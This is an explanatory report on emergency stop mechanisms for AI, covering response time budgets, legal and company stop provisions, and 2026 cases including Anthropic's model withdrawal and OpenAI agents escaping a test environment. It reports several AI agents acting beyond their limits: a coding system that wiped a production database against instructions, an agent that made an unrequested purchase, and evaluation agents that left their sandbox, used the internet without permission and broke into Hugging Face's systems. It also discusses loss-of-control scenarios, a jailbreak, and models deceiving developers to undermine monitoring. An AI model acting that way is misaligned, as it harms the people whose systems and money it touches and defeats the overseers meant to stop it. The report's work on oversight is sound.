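# Emergency oversight of AI: stop mechanisms, emergency powers and how to test them

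## What is an AI emergency, and what must oversight be able to do in one?

Emergency oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements people use to interrupt an AI system that is doing serious harm or is about to. The need for it has grown with AI agents, which are systems that can take actions using tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment account. A chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, but an agent may act on its own error and delete the wrong file, an example given by the legal scholar Oren Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Lawmakers have begun to require ways to halt AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" for systems it classes as high-risk. A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger, believes it is real, has the authority to press the button, and does so in time.

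ICRPaedia's *Emergency* (2019) defines an emergency in radiation protection as any non-routine situation that needs prompt action to limit harm to people, property or the environment, including one where the hazard is only perceived. Similarly, an AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing or about to cause serious harm and there is too little time for ordinary decision procedures. A lending model that treats applicants unfairly for years does serious harm, but it is not an emergency in this sense because a regulator has time to hold a hearing.

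The allowance for perceived hazards matters because people usually still dispute the facts while there is time to act. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, lists a few signs that should trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm. One is the escape of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

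Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) set a much higher threshold in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, reserving the word "emergency" for catastrophes with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They also say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Emergency oversight is like a fire escape because it is meant for use once prevention has failed.

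### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

Loss of control is the most debated cause of AI emergencies, and people define it differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for situations "where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition is more useful for planning a response, because people need a name for the situation before they have tried to regain control and found out whether they can.

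A broad definition can also be a problem, because it can include everyday mishaps. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct the system reliably, but neither looks like the kind of emergency that worries governments.

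Their answer is to separate degrees. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm). Three degrees came out of this:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 United States risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The wiped database and the unwanted purchase belong here.
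- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this class.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in extinction.

Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as actual loss of control. Their scheme helps clarify what people mean by the term, but it is less useful to someone on duty who has to decide what to do. It uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot identify a case that is very harmful but easy to interrupt, and the total is known only long after the decision. It also doesn't measure urgency. A deviation in a hospital's medication system could be an emergency for that hospital, whereas control over an economy might be lost over years, with no single hour when an alarm would make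 sense. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem".

In misuse, a person intends harm and the system helps. Responders can often deal with it by cutting off only that person's access. In an ordinary failure, nobody intends harm and nothing works against the repair, so responders can switch the system off, fix it and restore it. In a loss of control, they may have to assume that the system will work around the stop or tamper with the records they rely on. These categories overlap, because a person can deliberately direct a system to undermine control, and an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough power can also lead to loss of control.

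*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, the problem stops when someone cuts the connections between them. But an adversarial system adapts to what responders do.

Responders may not know in the first minutes which of these they face. In July 2026, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The first measure therefore has to make sense whatever the cause is.

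### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher's framework has four steps (detection, verification, response and recovery) and follows the cycle that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer-security incidents. For timing, it helps to split the response step into deciding, acting and confirming, which makes six stages in total.

1. **Detect.** A monitoring program or a person notices a sign of danger.
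2. **Verify.** Someone checks that the sign is real and which system it comes from.
3. **Decide.** A person with authority, or a program following a rule, chooses an intervention.
4. **Act.** Someone carries it out, for example by revoking the system's passwords or cutting its network connection.
5. **Confirm.** Someone establishes that the harmful activity has ceased, everywhere it was going on.
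6. **Recover.** People repair the damage, remove the cause and restart what is safe to restart.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists four kinds of failure in any loop where a controller steers a process, and they closely match the stages of this sequence. The controller may get late or false information, which is a failure of detection or verification. It may have good information but choose badly. It may choose well but have its command blocked. Or the command may arrive but the process may not respond as expected, which is why the sequence includes a stage for confirming the result.

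Even trained people often make bad choices when they have good information. Pilots have the equipment to break off an unstable landing approach and a rule that tells them to do so, but Perez cites a finding that they go around in only about 3 per cent of cases.

Confirming that an AI agent has stopped is harder than confirming it for a machine in one room. A halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a halt at one site may leave the activity running at another. Gruetzemacher argues that during recovery, responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they return to the conditions they started from, possibly with dormant copies of the system on other machines.

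### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and irreversible harm. All the stages up to confirmation have to fit inside it:

*detect + verify + decide + act + confirm < time to irreversible harm*

The sum includes the time needed to confirm that a stop worked, because discovering a failed stop is useful only if there is still time to try again. It leaves out recovery because that can take weeks.

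Engineers have long worked with sums like this. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) describes a "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time from a fault to a possible failure, within which both detection and reaction must finish. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a worked budget for a robot that must halt when someone crosses a light beam. The beam sensor takes 11 milliseconds, the safety controller's input and scan 19 to 50, the wireless link usually 30 to 39, and the robot's receiver 5 to 20. The mechanical stop then takes 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, most of the total, so a faster sensor would barely shorten it. The budget allows up to 192 milliseconds for the wireless link, about five times its usual delay, because a budget based on typical times would fail when the link is slow.

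In an invented case, an AI agent in a company's network begins to do something dangerous, and the harm becomes irreversible 60 minutes after the first sign. The company needs 80 minutes to respond: 10 to detect the sign, 30 to verify it, 15 to decide, 20 to act and 5 to confirm. It decides at minute 55, when there still seems to be time, but the action is not complete until minute 75, 15 minutes too late. Deciding faster would not be enough, because the response would take 65 minutes even if the decision were instant. The company would have to cut verification from 30 minutes to less than 10, or gain more time before the harm becomes irreversible.

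An automatic throttle gives people more time to respond. Suppose a program halves the agent's speed at minute 10, as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, and harm builds up in proportion to the agent's activity. The remaining 50 minutes become 100, so irreversible harm occurs at minute 110 instead of minute 60. The people still finish at minute 80, which is now 30 minutes before the harm becomes irreversible.

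If a throttle at minute 10 slows the agent to a fraction *r* of its speed, harm comes at minute 10 + 50/*r*, which is later than minute 80 whenever *r* is below about 71 per cent. A mild throttle is therefore enough if it comes early. If the company waits for verification and halves the speed only at minute 40, the remaining 20 minutes become 40, and harm comes at minute 80, just as the response ends.

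The arithmetic holds only if harm builds up gradually. A throttle does little against a single irreversible payment, or against weights that have already been copied elsewhere. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly notes that some accelerator failures are too fast for any active response, so the protection against them has to be in place beforehand. Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are much slower. Zhang and colleagues put them at 24 hours in California for the most urgent cases and 72 hours in New York. Those reports inform a government, but they come too late to help anyone stop a system within the hour.

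### From four questions to six parts

A response that is fast enough in theory can still fail because nobody has decided who does what. Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a technology into four questions.

*What can be interrupted?* The answer includes where a stop takes effect, how quickly, and what damage stopping may do. An escalator can simply halt, but a chemical plant holds heat and pressure, and cutting its power at the wrong moment can cause the release its operators feared. They therefore shut it down in a set order to reach a safe state, one in which it does no further harm. An AI agent's developer, the business that deploys it and the company that supplies the computers can each stop only part of it.

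Emergency stops differ in who may use them. Anyone present may stop an escalator. Perez contrasts this with an AI agent that controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat. The only person at home is a child, who can see the fire but has no permission to intervene because they have no account on the system.

*What evidence justifies an emergency response?* In process plants, engineers set thresholds in advance. For AI, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An assistant can drift from its task through a series of reasonable steps, and no single step may justify stopping it.

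A definition of an emergency has to settle whose knowledge counts in deciding whether there is one. On a railway, a passenger's alarm counts, as does the judgement of the driver and the controller. Perez sees this question as central to the dispute of June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US government order.

Even good answers to all four don't guarantee a timely stop. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and was trapped in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

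Perez's questions are meant for designing law. A mechanism that people will operate needs more concrete answers, which specify a *trigger* (the evidence, and whose reports count as evidence), a named *decider* with the authority to act, and a specific *action* based on what can be interrupted. It also needs a *deadline* from the time budget, a *proof of completion* from the confirming stage, and a *condition for restart* from recovery.

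The example below shows one way to turn the common assurance that "humans can intervene at any time" into a procedure. It uses an invented company whose agent installs software and could, by the company's estimate, do irreversible harm within 60 minutes.

| Part | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monitor records two attempts by the agent, within five minutes, to use a key that nobody issued to it, or an engineer on duty reports the same. |
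| Decider | The incident lead on duty has ten minutes to check the alert and order or refuse a stop. If the lead does not answer, a program orders it. |
| Action | At the trigger, a program halves the agent's speed. On the order, it revokes the agent's keys, cancels its scheduled jobs and ends its inference (the running of the model). |
| Deadline | The stop is complete and confirmed within 40 minutes of the first attempt. |
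| Proof of completion | For ten minutes, a log that the agent cannot alter shows no accepted request from its keys and no running job that it started. |
| Condition for restart | Someone other than the decider signs off the cause and the repair, and issues new keys. |

The company can now test this procedure by letting a harmless dummy agent try two forged keys on a Sunday night, without warning the incident lead. The procedure fails if no alert arrives, if a job is still running at minute 40, or if the log has a gap. No result from this test could have disproved the original assurance, because the company could always have said that somebody could have intervened.

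Passing a test is evidence only about the setup that the company tested. Sakharov distinguishes a protection that exists from one that people have shown to be available, and warns that a change in software or configuration can invalidate that evidence. If the company gives its agent a new tool, it has to run the test again.

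## Do existing commitments say what to do in an emergency?

Many governments and AI companies have promised in writing to keep AI under human control. To work in an emergency, such a promise needs the six parts described above: a trigger, a decider, an action, a deadline, proof of completion and a condition for restart. The best-known laws and company policies usually contain some of the first three. Few set a time limit for stopping a system, and none explains how anyone would confirm that a running system had stopped, or who could restart it.

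### Company frameworks

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. A promise like this helps a company decide whether to release a model, but not what to do when a model already in use is doing harm.

Perez finds the same limitation in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies describe when they would delay or withhold a model, but none has a provision for stopping one that is already running.

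Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay development and deployment if it is clearly ahead of its competitors in building a model that could automate AI research, or if competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In the first case, the delay lasts until Anthropic can argue convincingly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Losing the lead is an odd condition for restarting after an emergency, because a model does not become safer when a rival catches up.

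Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in other cases. That could include withdrawing a model from its users, but the policy doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or how quickly the company would have to act. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They decide this for reports that come out every three to six months. That schedule is reasonable for slow-moving risks, but the invented company in the previous section had 60 minutes.

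An earlier version of the policy also promised that Anthropic would run exercises to prepare for incidents. Version 3.4 no longer contains that promise, and none of the eight governance measures it lists is a readiness exercise. Anthropic may still run exercises. But the outside review it commissions about once a year checks whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments, so the reviewers have no reason to look for exercises that the policy no longer promises.

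In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical capability level until the company has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. A case from August 2026 suggests that such a halt can be partial. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Perez points out that development continued. That same month, OpenAI put a major training run on hold and planned to update the framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

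Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company judges before deployment whether a model's risk is unacceptable and, if so, withholds it from release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

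Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, written in 2022 for AI products in general, is closer to an operating procedure. Developers have to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. A company could use those times to set a deadline. But Perez notes that Microsoft's rules assume a system can be stopped and don't require anyone to make that possible.

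These documents are an incomplete guide to what the companies would do. Anthropic deals with some legal obligations in separate documents, and OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law that Perez's survey leaves out. Any of the companies may also have detailed emergency instructions that it keeps private. Outsiders can conclude only that the public frameworks contain no such instructions, so they cannot hold a company to them.

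Researchers have been more explicit that people must be able to stop a running system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. They list it under operation and monitoring, so it applies to agents at work and not just to decisions about release. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe it as "not a policy document", and it binds nobody. They write that no single actor can make agents safe, because developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects each control only part of the system. The interruptibility principle applies to all of them but doesn't specify which one has to act.

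### Duties to stop

The European Union's AI Act contains two main duties to stop a running system, both for systems it classes as high-risk. One falls on the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the other falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the provider must build the system so that the person assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and so that it halts "in a safe state". The Act therefore specifies who can act and what they can do, but it doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. This hardly matters for a system that only ranks job applications, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do more damage by halting at once than by finishing its current step.

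Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the provider writes the instructions, and deployers usually can't inspect the model. Perez therefore concludes that deployers have a duty to stop but no independent way to find out when they should. The duty also covers only the deployer's own use. If one hospital finds a dangerous fault and suspends the system, other hospitals may keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

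The Act connects these parties mostly by requiring them to notify one another. The deployer must inform the provider and the authorities, and a provider that takes corrective action must inform its distributors and deployers. These duties settle the order in which the parties learn of a problem but leave open who should act on it first, and who next.

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This trigger is better suited to emergencies than the European one because it depends on the danger, not on a company's view of its own product. The law is weaker on the shutdown itself, because the science minister can recommend that companies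 prepare for one but cannot require it. An agency could therefore make a valid request to a company that has no means of carrying it out. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision to fund research into how it might work.

Perez thinks Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns these responsibilities more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must record the incident and help with the repair. The competent authority can also require a suspension. These duties and powers apply only after a serious incident, which is too late if the first one is irreversible.

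### Duties to report

Most of the new law on AI incidents requires companies to report, and a company can comply fully while the system it reports on keeps running.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 for certain very grave or widespread cases. Similar limits apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's signatories also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are not acceptable, and those risks explicitly include people losing the ability to shut the model down. Each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

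California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

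The definitions in these two laws are more useful in an emergency than the deadlines. A critical safety incident includes a case where a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is a fairly precise description of a sign of loss of control, but it only triggers a report. Neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model or specifies what the report's recipient should do.

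The table compares the main provisions with the six parts.

| Provision | Trigger | Decider | Action | Deadline | Proof of completion | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Left to the overseer | Person assigned to oversight | Halt in a safe state | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Reason to think that use as instructed may create a risk | Deployer | Suspend its own use | None | None | None |
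| South Korea, Article 60(3) | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | None | None | None |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Serious incident | Developer and provider, or the authority | Fix, suspend or recall | "Promptly" | None | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | None | Report only | 15 days or 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | None | None |

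### Perez's survey of forty instruments

These provisions come from Perez's survey of forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Perez included texts whose main purpose is to govern AI and left out those that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as traffic law. For each text, Perez recorded whether it contains a binding stop requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt. Perez also noted what the halt would affect, from a running system to a product's presence on the market.

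Only seven of the forty have a binding requirement of any of these forms: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU's, Vietnam's and the older South Korean law. The others apply to a service or to someone's right to use one. In California, for example, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. This is a rare example of a stop with a firm deadline, but it has little to do with emergencies.

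The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how common stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and none of them requires a stop. If they counted as one entry, the result would be seven in 28. The survey also excludes general laws that a government could use against an AI system, so officials can sometimes act without an AI-specific power. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models.

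Perez's finding about what the texts lack holds however one counts them. No instrument provides for halting an agent at several sites at once, even though different companies may run the model and the program that acts on its outputs. None gives the order of the steps in a stop. Only a Chinese regulation covers preserving evidence, and only partly. It requires providers to store records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. No instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

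### Plans that nobody has practised

A company could make up for vague laws with a good plan of its own, but that plan would also have to work with other organisations' plans. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that company policies are strong on preventing harm but weak on coordinating a response when prevention fails. Companies have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but they don't disclose how they would get from a warning to a decision, so cloud companies, regulators and rival developers can't plan around one another. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Current frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for this, so the organisations involved might first discuss it during the crisis.

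Mengesha explains the gap through incentives. A company that prepares bears the cost, while the benefit is spread across society, so each company does less than would be best for all. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, where AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for a common set of scenarios. They would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and incompatible plans before an emergency. Mengesha presents this as an argument and did not systematically code the policies. The paper is also partly out of date, because it describes companies as having firm commitments to halt and cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company has since loosened.

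Somani and colleagues likewise found that companies had no consistent approach to escalating risks. In July 2025 they recommended that AI developers write well-defined escalation protocols and test them in regular training exercises. A year later, Anthropic no longer promised any exercises in its policy.

Experts at a closed meeting in London in December 2025 concluded more bluntly that many organisations have plans for AI incidents but often have not tested them. The meeting was a session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual event on AI and law, and its 36 participants from 12 countries included representatives of AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises their discussion under headings such as "Response capacity exists on paper only". According to this summary, staff may never have been trained, or may have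 been trained so long ago that they have forgotten what they learned, and teams may not know which other teams they depend on. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, exercises are mandatory and routine.

This is expert opinion. The Future Society doesn't count how many organisations have untested plans, and it notes that the points in its summary do not represent a consensus. But many of the participants came from the kinds of organisation they were describing. The recommendation would also provide the missing evidence, because developers and major deployers would have to demonstrate, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident.

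### Are the texts vague on purpose?

A company might reply that it leaves out details deliberately, because detailed rules soon go out of date and may reveal its defences.

There is some evidence that rules become outdated. Anthropic once required itself to assess its models comprehensively every three months. It found that this led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to as much as six months. It now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what a convincing argument for safety would have to show. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

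The worry about secrecy is also reasonable. The invented company in the previous section starts its response when an agent tries two forged keys within five minutes. If the company published this threshold, an attacker could have the agent try one key every six minutes without triggering the response.

Both arguments are strongest for the trigger. They also apply to some of the action, since stopping an agent with new tools may require new steps. They are much weaker for the other four parts. Attackers gain little from knowing that an incident lead has ten minutes to decide, or that someone else must approve the restart. A deadline may have to become shorter as systems get faster, but a company can revise a number. Anthropic has revised its whole policy four times since February 2026. The Future Society also warns that protocols can become obsolete as AI advances, and recommends regular drills.

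Companies and governments also have ways to share sensitive details without publishing them. Anthropic gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and publishes redacted versions. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and publishes an anonymised summary each year. Mengesha similarly suggests making the registry's scenarios public and restricting the response plans to those who need them.

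Neither of the reasons Anthropic gives for avoiding detailed rules explains why a company would drop a promise to run exercises. Such a promise reveals no defences, and it becomes more useful as systems change. Anthropic may have had another reason for dropping it.

Mengesha suggests that some of the vagueness serves companies' own interests, by preserving their bargaining power with regulators and competitors and leaving their managers free to decide as they like. Competition has clearly shaped Anthropic's policy. The first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whatever its merits against a pause in development, that argument has little force against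 an emergency stop lasting a few hours. Fixed triggers do have a real drawback, as Mengesha points out, because repeated false alarms damage a company's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards.

A company could address most of these concerns by publishing only part of its procedure. It could disclose who decides, how long they have to decide and how long the stop took in the last drill, while keeping private the number of forged keys that triggers the alarm.

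## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped in 2026?

Twice in the summer of 2026, people had to stop advanced AI systems at short notice. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The government knew about the release in advance. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to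 foreign military intelligence*.

The warning came two days later from Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, it told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. This is how Friday 12 June went, in US Eastern time, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*:

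- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- At 1 p.m., the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A source at Anthropic said that it gave no further details.
- At about 5:30 p.m., the government sent a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic puts its arrival at 5:21.
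- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign-national employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

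An order to exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 led Anthropic to cut off everyone that evening, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use its other models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

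### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government imposed the controls reluctantly. Other officials called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

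Anthropic acknowledges that it did not want to withdraw the model, but argues that the evidence did not justify asking it to do so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

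Accounts also differ on how much notice Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand, but officials describe hours of earlier talks. Both could be true if the morning's talks were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat until 1 p.m.

It is also unclear which danger the government was trying to stop. Besides the jailbreak, officials were concerned that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence supported it. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the suspicion.

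Each of these dangers calls for a different action. If the problem was the jailbreak, a ban on foreign users would not contain it, because an American criminal could use the same technique. If one group was misusing the model, Anthropic might have been able to close that group's accounts. The order best fits the worry about foreign intelligence, but Amazon had reported a different problem. A review by several agencies might have settled which danger mattered most, but none took place, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

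### Was there really a 90-minute emergency?

About a day passed between Amazon's call and the loss of access. The 90-minute deadline expired at 2:30 p.m. The letter arrived almost three hours later, and the model stayed online for about seven and a half hours past the deadline.

If irreversible harm was 90 minutes away, the response failed, because the models were still running after 90 minutes. If the harm was further away, the government had time to put its evidence in writing and let Anthropic's engineers answer it. Neither side's account explains where the 90-minute figure came from, so it can't be used to estimate the time budget.

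The deadline would have been difficult to meet in any case. Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to cut off access after receiving the letter. It may have spent some of that time arguing with officials, so the technical work could have been quicker.

The trigger was the part of the checklist that failed here. The government had someone willing to decide, an action and a deadline, but nobody had agreed in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic later acknowledged this, writing that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Without a standard, Anthropic could see a minor flaw in the same report that the government saw as evidence of a national security threat.

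### How the models came back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, about 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). Their foreign employees could use it, and so could Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the concern was who would use it, because the government could name every organisation on the list. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

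The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, almost three weeks after it had gone offline. Anthropic gives three pieces of evidence in support of its return:

- Several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also produced code that demonstrated an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.
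- Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.
- The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Only the second describes a repair. If weaker models could do the same things, that was as true on 12 June as on 1 July, which is a reason to think the stop was unnecessary. CAISI's verdict doesn't explain the change either. Anthropic reports that the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought highly of both, so it remains unclear why the government would find the old ones unacceptable and the new ones good enough. The 99 per cent figure is for one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new ones.

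The government's public explanation for lifting the controls still doesn't match Anthropic's. When Lutnick withdrew them, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A letter from him, seen by Reuters, also mentioned promises by Anthropic, including one to proactively look for and address security risks, DW reported. These are reasons to trust the company more, but they don't specify what it had to fix. Anthropic and the government seem to have negotiated the condition for restarting the models while they were offline.

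### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The second case began with ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it in an environment that is supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure what a model can do. In July, agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time of the last recorded action in the intrusion comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, quoted in the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

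| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident. They find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and take it offline. |
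| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face. |
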